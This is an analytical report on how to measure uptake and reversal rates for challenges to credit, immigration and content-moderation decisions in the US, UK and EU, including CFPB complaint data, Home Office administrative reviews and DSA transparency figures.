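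Not every European borrower has the right in practice, because a consumer generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private lender until national laws put it into effect. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass those laws. On 1 October 2026 the European Commission gave 16 of them, including France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, two months to finish doing so or risk referral to the Court of Justice, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros* (2026). It is too early to calculate an uptake or reversal rate because the rules are barely two weeks old.

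### How an American dispute becomes a code

American law focuses on giving rejected credit applicants reasons and data. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant of a refusal, and must give the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires it to name the bureau and disclose any score it used. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute what is in it. Neither law requires the lender to reconsider the application.

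Suppose the applicant with the wrongly recorded late payment writes to the bureau and encloses a bank statement showing that she paid on time. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if she sends more information during that period. It can drop a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous, for instance because the applicant hasn't said what is wrong.

Otherwise an employee or a program reads the letter and picks a code from a standard list. Her page of explanation may become a code meaning "disputes payment history". The bureau enters the code on an electronic form and sends it to the *furnisher*, the company that supplied the data, through a shared system called e-OSCAR. The form has space for about a line of text, and the bureau can attach her documents but can also send the form without them. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator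 of consumer finance, reported that the credit bureaus settled about 15% of disputed items themselves and passed the rest to furnishers.

The card company compares the form with its own records. If the bureau garbled the entry, the two won't match. But if the card company posted the payment to the wrong account, its records contain the same mistake as the credit file, so the comparison won't reveal it. An employee could find the error by opening the bank statement, but one who only compares the fields on the screen will report the late payment as verified, and the bureau will usually leave it in the file. The applicant can add a short statement to her file, complain to the CFPB or sue.

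Disputes can also remove accurate information, because the bureau must delete an item that it can't verify. If a furnisher doesn't answer in time, an accurate record of a missed payment disappears. The reversal rate of credit disputes therefore includes some deletions of accurate information. The rule also gives people a reason to dispute accurate debts in the hope that nobody replies.

### Millions of complaints, and what 40% relief means

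The bureaus don't regularly publish how many disputes they receive or how those end. The best current figures are counts of complaints to the CFPB, which passes each one to the company concerned and records its response. The total was 352,400 in 2019, 994,000 in 2021, about 1.3 million in 2022 and 1,657,600 in 2023. It then roughly doubled in each of the next two years, to 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Complaints therefore increased about fivefold from 2022 to 2025.

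About 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints concerned credit and consumer reporting. The CFPB sent 5.3 million of these to companies, which closed 51% with an explanation but no relief and 40% with non-monetary relief, such as a corrected entry. Companies gave another 10% an administrative response, meaning they said they could not act, for instance because they suspected fraud. They paid money in 0.02% of cases.

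The 40% is the closest figure to a reversal rate in credit reporting, but it differs from the rates for benefits and health insurance. Companies choose the category themselves. When the CFPB checked their choices, the most common mistake was recording "explanation" when the consumer had received relief, so the true share may be a little higher. Relief also covers more than corrected data, and a deletion doesn't prove that the entry was wrong.

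The counts are also of complaints rather than people. A consumer can name up to four companies in one submission, and the CFPB sends a separate complaint to each. One mistaken debt that appears at all three national bureaus can therefore produce four complaints, one to each bureau and one to the debt collector, and the statistics will show four successes if all four companies correct the entry.

It is unclear how many of these complaints are second attempts. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found that around 90% of consumers who complained about the three national bureaus between January 2024 and June 2025 said they had already raised the problem with the bureau. Experian's records showed an even higher share in most months, but Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. The three companies hold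 files on largely the same population, so differences in record-keeping, or in what each counts as a dispute, are a more likely explanation than differences among their consumers. The discrepancy affects how the 40% should be interpreted. If consumers are right, companies granted relief in many cases where a first investigation had failed, whereas if Equifax and TransUnion are right, most of their complaints were first requests.

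The bureaus' mix of responses also changes over time. In 2021 they began giving mostly administrative responses, and in 2022 all three went back to mostly substantive ones, so the share of complaints with relief can jump without any change in the accuracy of credit files. The bureaus can also report whether their first investigation found an error by the furnisher. Only Equifax recorded any such errors over those 18 months, so the other two bureaus' responses can't be used to identify which lenders supply bad data.

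### Errors, credit repair or chatbots

Consumer advocates such as Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) attribute the huge number of complaints to mistakes and other problems with credit reports, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB accused of siding with credit bureaus on complaints*. The CFPB's current leadership puts more weight on misuse. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), it blames credit-repair firms, which charge people to get negative entries removed, as well as social media advice, AI tools, and businesses that dispute accurate information to raise scores.

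There are enough errors for Wu to be right about many of the complaints. If the Federal Trade Commission's old finding still held, one in five of the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files, or 40 million people, would have something a bureau would change on request. That is far more than the number who complained. Wu's argument is more plausible if the error rate stayed about the same and more people began to ask for corrections, because it is hard to believe that credit files became five times less accurate in three years.

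Differences between states suggest that the number of complaints depends heavily on the filing habits of consumers, or of firms acting for them. Dividing the CFPB's state counts by 2020 census populations gives about 4,300 credit reporting complaints per 100,000 residents in Georgia and 150 in Vermont. Georgia may well have more errors per person, because a larger share of its residents have debts in collection, but it is unlikely to have nearly 30 times as many.

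The evidence for fraud is weaker than the CFPB implies. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints, or 8% of those the CFPB sent them, because they suspected the consumer of fraud. One national credit bureau returned more than 90% of these. Fraudsters might have targeted that bureau, but it seems more likely that it labels complaints as suspected fraud more freely than its competitors do. It has an incentive to do so, since the CFPB's public database leaves out complaints returned for this reason. The figure is also a poor measure of credit repair, because credit repair firms can submit genuine errors for paying clients and consumers can dispute real debts without any help.

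AI probably accounts for some of the recent growth in complaints, but they had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The CFPB says that language models and AI agents help bad actors flood the system, but doesn't estimate how many complaints these tools wrote. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service examined a sample of recent complaints about banks, insurers and other financial firms, and up to a third appeared to be AI-generated or heavily AI-assisted, Lipson reports in *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*. Some people sent more than 200 pages in reply to a six-page provisional decision. The ombudsman also said that AI could help people explain their complaints more clearly, and AI-written complaints can describe real errors as well as imaginary ones.

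For the same reason, wording is a poor test of whether a complaint is genuine. *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, recounts that in 2023 the CFPB was concerned that the bureaus' software rejected batches of complaints that shared phrases. The CFPB was also concerned that the bureaus would have to work out how to treat letters drafted with ChatGPT. Software that filters by shared phrases can reject honest complaints copied from a template and accept false ones that a chatbot has worded differently each time. The bureaus also use templates, and the CFPB found that they had sent some replies, nearly unchanged, more than 1,000 times.

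All three explanations are probably partly right, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much of the growth each accounts for. Determining that would require a random sample of complaints and an independent check of each disputed item against the original account records.

The 2026 figures may be even harder to interpret. According to NCLC (2026), people filing a complaint since 4 February have seen warnings not to complain about a credit report unless they have already filed a dispute with the credit bureau. NCLC called the new statements that consumers must agree to "onerous and legally dubious". WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reported that a proposal to cut the CFPB's staff would leave its complaints team 40% smaller than at the start of 2025. If complaints fall this year, the cause could be fewer spurious filings, discouraged consumers,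 or people taking their disputes to the credit bureaus, where the public can't count them.

### Who reviews a refused loan?

Credit disputes and CFPB complaints mostly concern data. Figures on lenders reconsidering their own refusals are much rarer, and the best known come from a British scheme for small businesses. In 2011 the largest UK banks agreed to let businesses appeal when a bank turned down a loan or overdraft. An employee who had not made the original decision reviewed the application. The banks also appointed an independent external reviewer, Russel Griggs, to audit the process and publish reports.

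Businesses made a little over 2,000 appeals in the first year, and the banks reversed about 40% of the refusals. The banks decided these appeals themselves, as first-level review, and Griggs audited how they handled them. Both credit-scoring software and bank staff had made the original refusals. Reversals included cases where the bank and the business agreed on a loan that was not necessarily the one first requested, and some businesses supplied new information. So the 40% can't be read as the share of refusals that were mistaken on the original evidence. It does show that lenders can find many loans they are willing to make among those they have refused, at least when an outsider is checking. It is unknown whether this holds for consumer loans, where the sums are smaller and a manual review takes more of the profit.

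Ombudsman figures are more up to date, but they mostly don't measure how often refused applications are reversed. In the mid-2020s the Financial Ombudsman Service found for the consumer in roughly a third of all complaints. It publishes rates for products such as credit cards and personal loans, but doesn't separate out refused applications. Many of the credit complaints it received in those years came from people who said a lender should have refused them because they could not afford the debt. A high uphold rate for loans may therefore mean that lenders approved too many people.

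Consumer lenders in Britain, the EU and the United States do not routinely publish how many refused applicants ask for reconsideration or how many of those requests succeed, so outsiders can't calculate an uptake rate, a reversal rate or a reversed share for consumer lending. The new directive won't make these figures public by itself, because Article 18 requires lenders to document their assessment procedures and the information they use, but not to report requests for review.

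US mortgage data come closest to what is needed to count disputes and reversals. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most lenders report each application, whether they denied it and, in most cases, why. Researchers can therefore count each lender's denials, but the records have no field for whether the applicant asked the lender to reconsider.

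## Counting reviews and appeals in immigration

Someone refused a visa, permission to stay or asylum may have up to four options. The first level of review is an *administrative review*, carried out by the immigration department itself. A tribunal appeal goes to an independent judge, who can hear the applicant and overrule the department, while judicial review covers only whether the decision was lawful. The person can also apply again and pay another fee.

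Official statistics count a fresh application as a new case, not a challenge to the old refusal, even though reapplying is the only realistic option for many people. Someone refused an ordinary British visitor visa generally can't get an administrative review, and can appeal only on human rights grounds. Few people would hire a lawyer to seek judicial review over a short visit. If the visitor applies again with better bank statements and gets the visa, the official figures include one refusal and one approval, but no reversal.

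### Britain swaps appeals for reviews

Before the Immigration Act 2014, people could appeal to a tribunal against 17 types of immigration decision. The Act cut this to four, mainly concerning asylum, human rights and EU law. Students, skilled workers and many others got administrative review instead, which already existed for some visa refusals abroad. Applicants pay £80, refundable if they win, and an official at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, checks whether a colleague made a "caseworking error", such as misapplying a rule or overlooking a document. Applicants can add new evidence only in narrow circumstances. People make the original decisions and carry out the reviews, using software to manage the files.

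Far fewer people seem to have used the new right to a review than the old right of appeal. According to the Home Office's *Review of appeals process changes in the Immigration Act 2014* (2026), the government expected the Act to remove 39,500 appeals a year, or nearly 400,000 in a decade. The evaluation estimates that reviews saved taxpayers £182 million between 2014 and 2024, at about £1,170 for each appeal avoided. Dividing the total saving by the saving per appeal gives roughly 155,000 reviews.

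The comparison is rough because some people who lost their appeal rights probably made human rights claims, which still carried an appeal, and because the number of refusals changed over the decade. The 155,000 also include reviews under schemes that did not exist before 2014, so a like-for-like total would be lower. The savings estimate assumes that everyone who asked for a review would otherwise have appealed, and it leaves out people who would have appealed but didn't ask for a review.

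The share of eligible refusals that go to review would show how often people use this right, but the Home Office does not publish regular statistics on reviews or on the refusals that qualify for one. Tuckett (2026) found in *An inspection of Administrative Reviews* that the main review unit kept its records in spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. The spreadsheet for applicants already in Britain had nearly 8,000 entries with an outcome date but no outcome.

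### Why the reversal rate fell from 49% to 8%

Parliament doubted that the Home Office could review its own decisions properly, so the Act required a report from the chief inspector of borders and immigration. Bolt (2016), in *An inspection of the Administrative Review processes*, found that 8% of early reviews for applicants in Britain succeeded. In 2012–13, the tribunal had allowed 49% of appeals by people applying to extend their stay, which were broadly similar cases.

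Those two rates measure different things, because a judge could allow an appeal for reasons that a reviewer can't consider. The Home Office estimated that caseworking errors accounted for about 60% of the appeals it lost. About 29% of all appeals therefore succeeded because of such an error (0.49 × 0.60), which is the fairer figure to compare with the 8%. The department had promised to compare the success rate of reviews with the 60%, which would have been a mistake, since that is a share of successful appeals and not of all appeals. It doesn't seem to have done so, as *An inspection of Administrative Reviews* (Bolt, 2020) found no evidence that anyone had monitored the rate for this purpose.

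The drop from 29% to 8% could mean that officials were making better decisions, that different people were challenging them, or that reviewers were missing errors. To find out, the inspectors reread 140 reviews for applicants in Britain. Reviewers had correctly reversed seven refusals and had upheld 11 that they should have withdrawn. So about 13% of the 140 refusals were wrong under the department's own rules, but reviewers had corrected only seven, or 5% of the total.

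Missed errors therefore explain perhaps a third of the gap, and better decisions may explain some of the rest. But the sample was small and mostly concerned students. The inspectors also worked from the files, so they would have missed any mistake that only a hearing or a new document could reveal.

Lack of independence is the obvious suspect for the missed errors, but the early figures don't fit that explanation well.

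| Early reviews | Applicants in Britain | Applicants abroad | At the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Junior staff in a separate team | A manager, usually at the same visa post | A higher officer, usually at the same port |
| Success rate | 8% | 21% | 22% |
| Wrong refusals upheld in the inspectors' sample | 11 in 140 files | 7 in 65 files | None in 40 files |

The reviewers who worked in another city from the original decision-makers, under different managers, reversed the fewest decisions. Most had never handled this kind of case, and they looked only at the points the applicant had raised. Reviewers abroad and at the border were a grade higher and examined the whole decision. Their cases were also different, so the table can't prove that experience matters more than separation. It does suggest that moving reviewers to another office achieves little if they don't know the rules.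 It can't show what a judge would have done, because all three groups worked for the Home Office.

In seven of the 11 cases where reviewers in Britain wrongly upheld a refusal, the Home Office backed down after the applicant threatened or began judicial review. Those seven still appear in the review statistics as correct refusals.

### Refusals that a reviewer cannot fault

By 2019 reviewers were generally good at finding objective mistakes, such as overlooked evidence or a visa of the wrong length. But Bolt judged the process "of little or no value" when an official had refused someone for not being credible. The reviewer normally sees the same evidence as the official and asks only whether the judgment was unreasonable.

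Suppose an official refuses a student because her interview answers sounded rehearsed. A judge could question her and read a letter from her tutor. A reviewer has only the record of the interview and may fairly conclude that a reasonable official could have disbelieved her. The review is then correct by its own standard, even if she is a genuine student. Better-trained reviewers would not help her, because the refusal doesn't count as an error.

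In their latest sample, from 2024–25, the inspectors doubted the reasoning in only one of 114 decisions by the main review unit. But they had concerns about seven of 11 decisions by the separate unit that handles refusals at the border. That unit's reversal rate, excluding invalid and withdrawn requests, fell from 22% in 2022 to about 14% in 2024. Either better decisions at airports or weaker reviews could explain the fall.

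### Waiting a year or applying again

When ministers proposed administrative review, they promised an answer within 28 days, and until 2019 the Home Office mostly kept that promise. The average wait in 2024 was 362 days, compared with three or four months for an appeal in 2013. In June 2025 the main unit had 28,193 cases waiting. Part of the problem was a surge in 2021, when the unit received around 13,000 requests under an old agreement with Turkey but had forecast 164.

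Someone with a university place for September can't wait a year for a review. One respondent told Tuckett's inspectors that students generally prefer to apply again, even when the official has clearly made a mistake. A new application automatically cancels the review. One applicant asked for a review in June 2021 and reapplied in August 2023. A caseworker first received the file in August 2024, 1,160 days after the unit had validated the request, and closed it as withdrawn, so any error in the original refusal will never be counted in the statistics. Withdrawn and rejected requests rose from 23% of all requests in 2021 to 35.5% in the first half of 2025, though many of these were invalid.

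People already in Britain can benefit from delay, because those who request a review in time can usually keep their existing permission to stay until it ends, however weak their case. A long queue therefore gives some of them a reason to request a hopeless review, while people abroad have a reason to abandon a strong one. Uptake may rise in Britain and fall abroad, while the reversal rate falls in both groups.

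Even a successful review may not lead to a visa. The main unit can't issue visas to people abroad, so it sends those cases back to the office that refused them. In September 2024 it overturned the refusal of visas to two children who had applied to join a parent coming to Britain as a care worker. Both applications were still marked as refused in July 2025.

Reviews have nevertheless corrected at least one recurring mistake. The unit noticed that officials were refusing short-term students solely for not showing where their money came from, when the officials could have asked for the missing information. It raised this with the officials' managers, and the error rate it reported fell from 65% in August to October 2024 to 21% in the following three months. Such feedback works best when it is quick. On some routes, officials were hearing about mistakes they had made more than two years earlier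 and had since stopped making.

### The Settlement Scheme's more generous reviews

The EU Settlement Scheme lets EU citizens and their families stay in Britain if they lived there before it left the EU. Software checked applicants' tax and benefit records for proof of residence, and an official made the decision. Someone with gaps in those records, perhaps from time spent caring for a child, could get temporary "pre-settled" status despite being entitled to permanent status.

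From November 2018, applicants could ask the Home Office's review unit to reconsider a decision. Reviewers could accept or request new evidence, and applicants could make a fresh application at the same time without losing the review. Bolt found that few people asked for a review compared with the number of eligible decisions, but that reviewers overturned a much higher share of decisions than in other reviews. He attributed the higher share to the new evidence and the department's determination to help these applicants.

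The same unit, in the same department, therefore reversed many more decisions when its rules allowed it to. This is good evidence that the narrow scope of ordinary reviews keeps their reversal rate down. It is weaker evidence that officials made mistakes in the original decisions, because they could not have overlooked a document, such as a tenancy agreement, that they had never seen.

New evidence takes time to assess. Settlement Scheme reviews, which allow it, took an average of 523 days in 2024. The Home Office blames them for delaying other reviews too, and has ruled out accepting new evidence more widely. But the unit's targets suggest that volume and staffing contributed at least as much to the delays. In 2025 it expected a caseworker to complete 1.6 Settlement Scheme reviews a day, compared with 1.8 reviews for other applicants in Britain, who generally can't submit new evidence. The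 government ended the right to request a Settlement Scheme review in April 2024, leaving tribunal appeal as the only formal challenge. It believes this is partly why appeals are rising again.

### Asylum appeals and the American queue

People refused asylum in Britain still have a right of appeal, and most use it. In Home Office figures following people who claimed asylum between 2004 and 2021, about three-quarters of those refused asylum appealed, and about a third of the appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore reversed around 25% of refusals, compared with 9% of denials in Medicare Advantage. Asylum seekers have far more to lose, and they normally can't be removed while an appeal is pending.

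More recently the tribunal has allowed a little under half of asylum appeals. About 51,000 appeals were waiting at the end of March 2025, roughly seven times as many as two years earlier, and the queue kept growing that year. The Home Office had sped up its decisions and cleared much of its own backlog of claims, and many of the people it refused then appealed.

The government is considering moving some asylum appeals from the tribunal to a new body independent of the Home Office. *Current inspections*, a page from the chief inspector's office (ICIBI), announces an inspection of the Home Office's pre-appeal reviews, in which the department reconsiders a refusal after the person has appealed and can withdraw it before the hearing. As with disability benefits, the tribunal's reversal rate will depend partly on how many weak decisions the department withdraws first.

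In the United States, immigration judges decide whether to deport people, and the Board of Immigration Appeals reviews their decisions. Both belong to the Justice Department, so the Board is less independent than the British tribunal. The Board had about 37,000 pending appeals in September 2015 and just over 200,000 in September 2025. The department cut the number of permanent Board members from 28 to 15 in April 2025.

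In February 2026 the department issued a rule to shrink the queue by hearing fewer appeals. It would have cut the deadline for filing most appeals from 30 days to 10. The Board would also have dismissed every appeal without considering its merits unless a majority of permanent members voted within 10 days to take it. A federal judge in Washington blocked these central parts of the rule in March, just before they were due to take effect.

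Such a rule would make reversal rates almost meaningless. If the Board accepted five appeals out of 100 and reversed three decisions, its reversal rate would be 60% of accepted appeals but 3% of all appeals. The other 95 people would lose even though the Board had not decided whether the judge was right in their cases.

### Software that sorts people before anyone decides

Immigration departments mostly use software to decide which cases officials see first and how closely they look. The Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends people for enforcement action such as removal. Documents obtained in 2024 by Privacy International, a campaign group, showed that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one. The Home Office did not specifically tell people that the tool had processed their case.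 People facing removal might be able to challenge it, but they would be unlikely to know that software had recommended it.

Until 2020 the Home Office also used software to rate visa applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality. Officials examined red applications more closely and refused more of them. The Home Office dropped the system after campaigners went to court. An administrative review would have been a poor way to discover this unequal scrutiny, because a reviewer checks whether the stated reasons for refusal fit the rules. A red application might have lacked a required document, but an official might not have noticed the same gap in a green one.

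Canada's immigration department sorts visitor visa applications with a model trained on past decisions. The model can approve straightforward applicants on the main requirements, and an officer then checks for security and similar concerns. Officers assess all other applications, and the model doesn't refuse anyone or recommend refusal. Since July 2025 the department has sent officers' notes with many refusal letters. The notes help applicants understand the officer's reasons, but they need not explain why the model left the application for an officer to assess. A refused applicant can't appeal but can apply again or ask the Federal Court for permission to seek judicial review.

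The EU's travel authorisation system, ETIAS, will cover travellers who don't need a visa. Its official timetable set its launch for the last quarter of 2026, followed by a transition of at least six months. Software will compare each application with police and migration databases and with a set of risk indicators. It can approve an application automatically, but an official in a participating country must examine any match and make any refusal. Refused travellers will receive the legal ground and details of how to appeal in the country that refused them. They may not learn from a ground such as "security risk" which indicator or database entry caused the match. It is too early for any useful count of refusals or appeals.

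### Seven days, or a signature at the airport

The time limit for requesting an administrative review is shortest for people in immigration detention, who are least able to act. They have seven days to understand the refusal, find advice and submit an online form. Other applicants in Britain normally have 14 days, and those abroad have 28. The Home Office can accept a late request if refusing it would be unfair, but the applicant has to know that they can ask.

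In Britain, a review of an immigration decision ends if the person leaves the country. In the United States, a person who leaves while appealing against deportation is generally treated as having withdrawn the appeal. Some people leave because they can't bear to stay in detention or because they need to see a sick relative. The figures don't separate their cases from those of people who changed their minds.

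People can also waive the right to a review before they have had time to think. British border officers sometimes offer a waiver to travellers whose permission to enter they have just cancelled. Internal audits in 2021 found notes suggesting possible coercion in three cases, though staff in the border review unit said in 2025 that complaints had stopped. The form used at Heathrow tells travellers that they need not decide that day, but it also asks whether they intend to request a review. If they say no, the officer moves on to the waiver. Tuckett reports that inspectors were concerned this could encourage people under stress to give up the right. The review unit received only 237 requests in 2024. It doesn't always receive the signed waivers, so it can't tell how many other travellers gave up the right at the desk.

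## Counting appeals against content moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large online platforms to publish complaint figures, which are probably the largest public record of people challenging decisions by software. Software makes most, but not all, of the initial moderation decisions.

### From a removed post to a court

When a platform removes a post, shows it to fewer people or suspends an account, it must send the user a *statement of reasons*. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that the statement must give a specific reason, cite the law or platform rule behind it, and disclose any use of software. In the first half of 2025, 99% of decisions enforced the platforms' own terms, according to the Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Most disputes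 are therefore about a company's rules on matters such as nudity or spam, rather than the law.

The user can then complain to the platform for a first-level review. So can someone who reported a post that the platform decided to leave up. After that, either can go to an out-of-court dispute body, an independent organisation certified under Article 21 of the DSA. Nine of these bodies operate in eight member states, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. (Eder and Russo work for one of them, User Rights in Berlin.) Platforms pay for the procedure, and users generally pay nothing.

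A platform only has to engage with a dispute body in good faith, and the body can't force it to restore anything. A court can issue a binding order, and users can go to court without trying the other steps first, but few people will sue over a deleted post.

### 165 million complaints, out of how many decisions?

The European Commission reports that in the DSA's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Its announcement doesn't include the total number of decisions, so calculating the uptake rate requires another source.

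Platforms must send their statements of reasons for moderation decisions to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. In August 2026 it held 3.71 billion statements from the previous 180 days, submitted by 365 platforms. The 165 million complaints average about 41 million per half-year. Dividing that by the number of statements gives an uptake rate of 1.1%. The rate is rough because it compares complaints from earlier years with decisions from 2026.

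The denominator includes removed posts, suspended accounts and withdrawn product listings, whether a person or software made the decision. Product listings far outnumber the rest. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of them a month, according to *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*. A shop that loses 3,000 listings because of a formatting error will probably correct the file and upload it again rather than complain. The 1.1% is therefore a poor measure of how often people complain when they lose a post or an account.

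The database also leaves out decisions to take no action on a reported post, because the platform hasn't restricted anyone's content. Complaints about those decisions may still be among the 165 million.

### Comparing platforms in the second half of 2025

Platforms used to report in different formats and for different periods, but since July 2025 they have had to use a common template. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced the first reports to use it, which cover July to December 2025. Most of the very large platforms published a second round of these reports in August 2026.

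*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of the first round, counts 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome. Platforms reversed their original decision in 17.7 million of these cases, or 39%. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes. The overall reversal rate would be 28% if Google rejected all of those complaints and 56% if it accepted them all.

Marketplaces raise the overall reversal rate to 39%. Google Shopping reversed 90% of the decisions that users contested, SHEIN 94% and Amazon 67%. The social platforms in the table below reversed a combined 35%.

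The table's denominators come from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), which compiles the number of actions each platform reported taking on its own initiative for breaches of its terms.

| July to December 2025 | Actions | Complaints | Uptake rate | Reversal rate | Reversed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 15.4 million | 6.0% | 46% | 2.8% |
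| Facebook and Instagram | 227.7 million | 15.3 million | 6.7% | 36% | 2.4% |
| YouTube, including ads | 78.2 million | 7.0 million | 9.0% | 10% | 0.9% |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.13 million | 0.7% | 12% | 0.1% |

These uptake rates are approximate, because complaints can concern earlier decisions or posts that the platform left up. But in the three largest rows, they are several times higher than 1.1% and not far below the 11.5% for denials in Medicare Advantage. A deleted video usually matters far less than a refused hospital bed, but complaining about it on a phone takes a few taps.

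YouTube has the highest uptake rate in the table and the lowest reversal rate. Repeat complainers may explain some of this. The DSA lets platforms temporarily stop processing complaints from people who repeatedly submit manifestly unfounded ones. YouTube did this about 1.5 million times in those six months, compared with fewer than 140,000 times for all the other very large platforms combined. YouTube may also be less willing to reverse its decisions, or quicker to call a complaint unfounded.

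According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions later proved accurate, which leaves 2.4% that were wrong. Yet TikTok reversed the equivalent of 2.8% of its actions after complaints alone, and that figure excludes mistakes nobody challenged. The two percentages cover different sets of decisions, and some reversals may reflect a more lenient second review rather than an error. Even so, it is hard to see how both could be good measures of the same system's errors.

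Complaints may also be increasing. In the second half of 2024, users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the companies reversed 35% of them, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*. A year later, the same companies received 30.7 million complaints and reversed 41% of the decisions. But the newer count appears to include suspended accounts and other restrictions, while the older one covers only removed content. At Facebook, complaints about closed accounts outnumber complaints about removed posts, so this difference could account for much of the growth.

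### Facebook's own figures

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the previous half-year, offers a partial check on these totals. Users whose content or accounts Facebook had restricted made about 7.8 million complaints, and Meta reversed about 2.1 million of the decisions, or 27%. (These figures include some complaints about advertising on Instagram, which Meta couldn't separate.) People who had reported something that Facebook left up made another 2.8 million complaints, of which 8% succeeded. Combining the two groups lowers the reversal rate to 22%, so a platform's rate can change by several points depending on whose complaints it counts.

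The filing also breaks the figures down by type of decision.

| Facebook, January to June 2025 | Actions | Automated | Uptake rate | Reversal rate | Reversed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and other content removed | 23.8 million | 81% | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |
| Posts shown to fewer people | 10.2 million | 81% | 4.2% | 31% | 1.3% |
| Marketplace listings removed | 10.1 million | 52% | 1.4% | 8% | 0.1% |
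| Accounts closed | 108.7 million | 97% | 3.5% | 23% | 0.8% |

Most of the actions were account closures. Facebook made nearly all of these closures under its "account integrity" rules, which are aimed largely at fake accounts. Someone running 10,000 fake accounts has little reason to contest each closure, so real people who lost their accounts probably appealed at a much higher rate than 3.5%. The filing doesn't include the number of real people who lost accounts.

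Reversal rates also vary with the rule. Users contested 14% of removals for nudity and sexual activity, and Facebook restored the content in 55% of those cases. For bullying, users contested 23% of removals, and Facebook reversed 17% of those. Software made 94% of the nudity removals, while people were involved in most of the bullying removals, so the gap might partly reflect software making more mistakes than people. The kind of rule probably matters too, because software also made 99% of spam removals, and Facebook reversed only 27% of those that users contested. A reviewer can also settle whether a photo shows a nipple more easily than whether a joke between two strangers is bullying.

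Reviewers may also lack the kind of new evidence that often wins benefit and immigration appeals. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta doesn't let EU users add explanations or supporting evidence to their appeals, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaching the DSA.

Unlike the French insurer in the opening example, Meta also uses complaints to look for faults in its software. It monitors how often users appeal each automated tool's decisions and how often they win. If the numbers look abnormal, engineers may investigate, have people check a sample of the tool's recent decisions, or switch the tool off. The filing doesn't cover how many investigations took place or whether Meta later restored posts by users who had never complained.

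### Two official records that disagree

The statements of reasons and the platforms' own reports should describe the same decisions. Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million statements from eight social platforms with those platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, and found substantial inconsistencies at all eight.

Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest had the closest match between the own-initiative actions they reported and the statements they submitted, with differences of less than 10%. YouTube reported 30 million such actions on users' content but had submitted only about 170,000 matching statements. Snapchat reported 19.8 million and submitted 690,000. X reported 20.9 million and submitted none, because it sends statements only about illegal content.

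An uptake rate can depend heavily on which record supplies the denominator. Snapchat's rate is 0.7% using its report but 5% using all its statements in the database. The same switch raises TikTok's from 6% to 9%. The reports are probably the better choice, since Trujillo and colleagues found them generally more complete and consistent than the database, but both records come from the platforms.

The database also doesn't reliably show whether a person or software made the first decision. It lists 42% of decisions as fully automated, but the true share is probably higher. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automation in their reports but marked none of their statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, even though it had acted on the day the content appeared. *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) found that platforms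 enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically in an earlier set of 439 million statements.

### What outside reviewers find when they can see the post

Very few users take disputes to outside bodies. They took 14,989 in the second half of 2025, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. In the same period, users lost about 27.6 million internal complaints, or roughly 1,800 for every outside dispute.

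Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, which covers April 2025 to March 2026, provides the most detailed results. The Centre operates under Article 21 and handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, meaning they fell within its remit and contained enough information. It had made 10,285 decisions by the end of March.

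To review a dispute, the Centre asks the platform for the disputed post or other content. If the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, the Centre may issue a *default decision* in the user's favour without seeing the content. It did this in 7,378 cases, or 72% of its decisions. In the other 2,907 cases, it saw the content and overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions.

| What the user disputed | Decisions after seeing the content | Overturned | Default decisions |
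|---|---|---|---|
| Content the platform left up | over 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| Content the platform removed | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| A suspended account | under 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |

Counting default decisions with the others would give users a success rate of 88%, but a default decision shows only that the platform didn't send the content. It is not evidence that the original decision was wrong. This matters most for suspended accounts, where the Centre could examine few suspensions and upheld about two-thirds of those. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes say that they can't find the content, or that Article 21 doesn't cover suspensions for repeated violations, a claim the Centre disputes.

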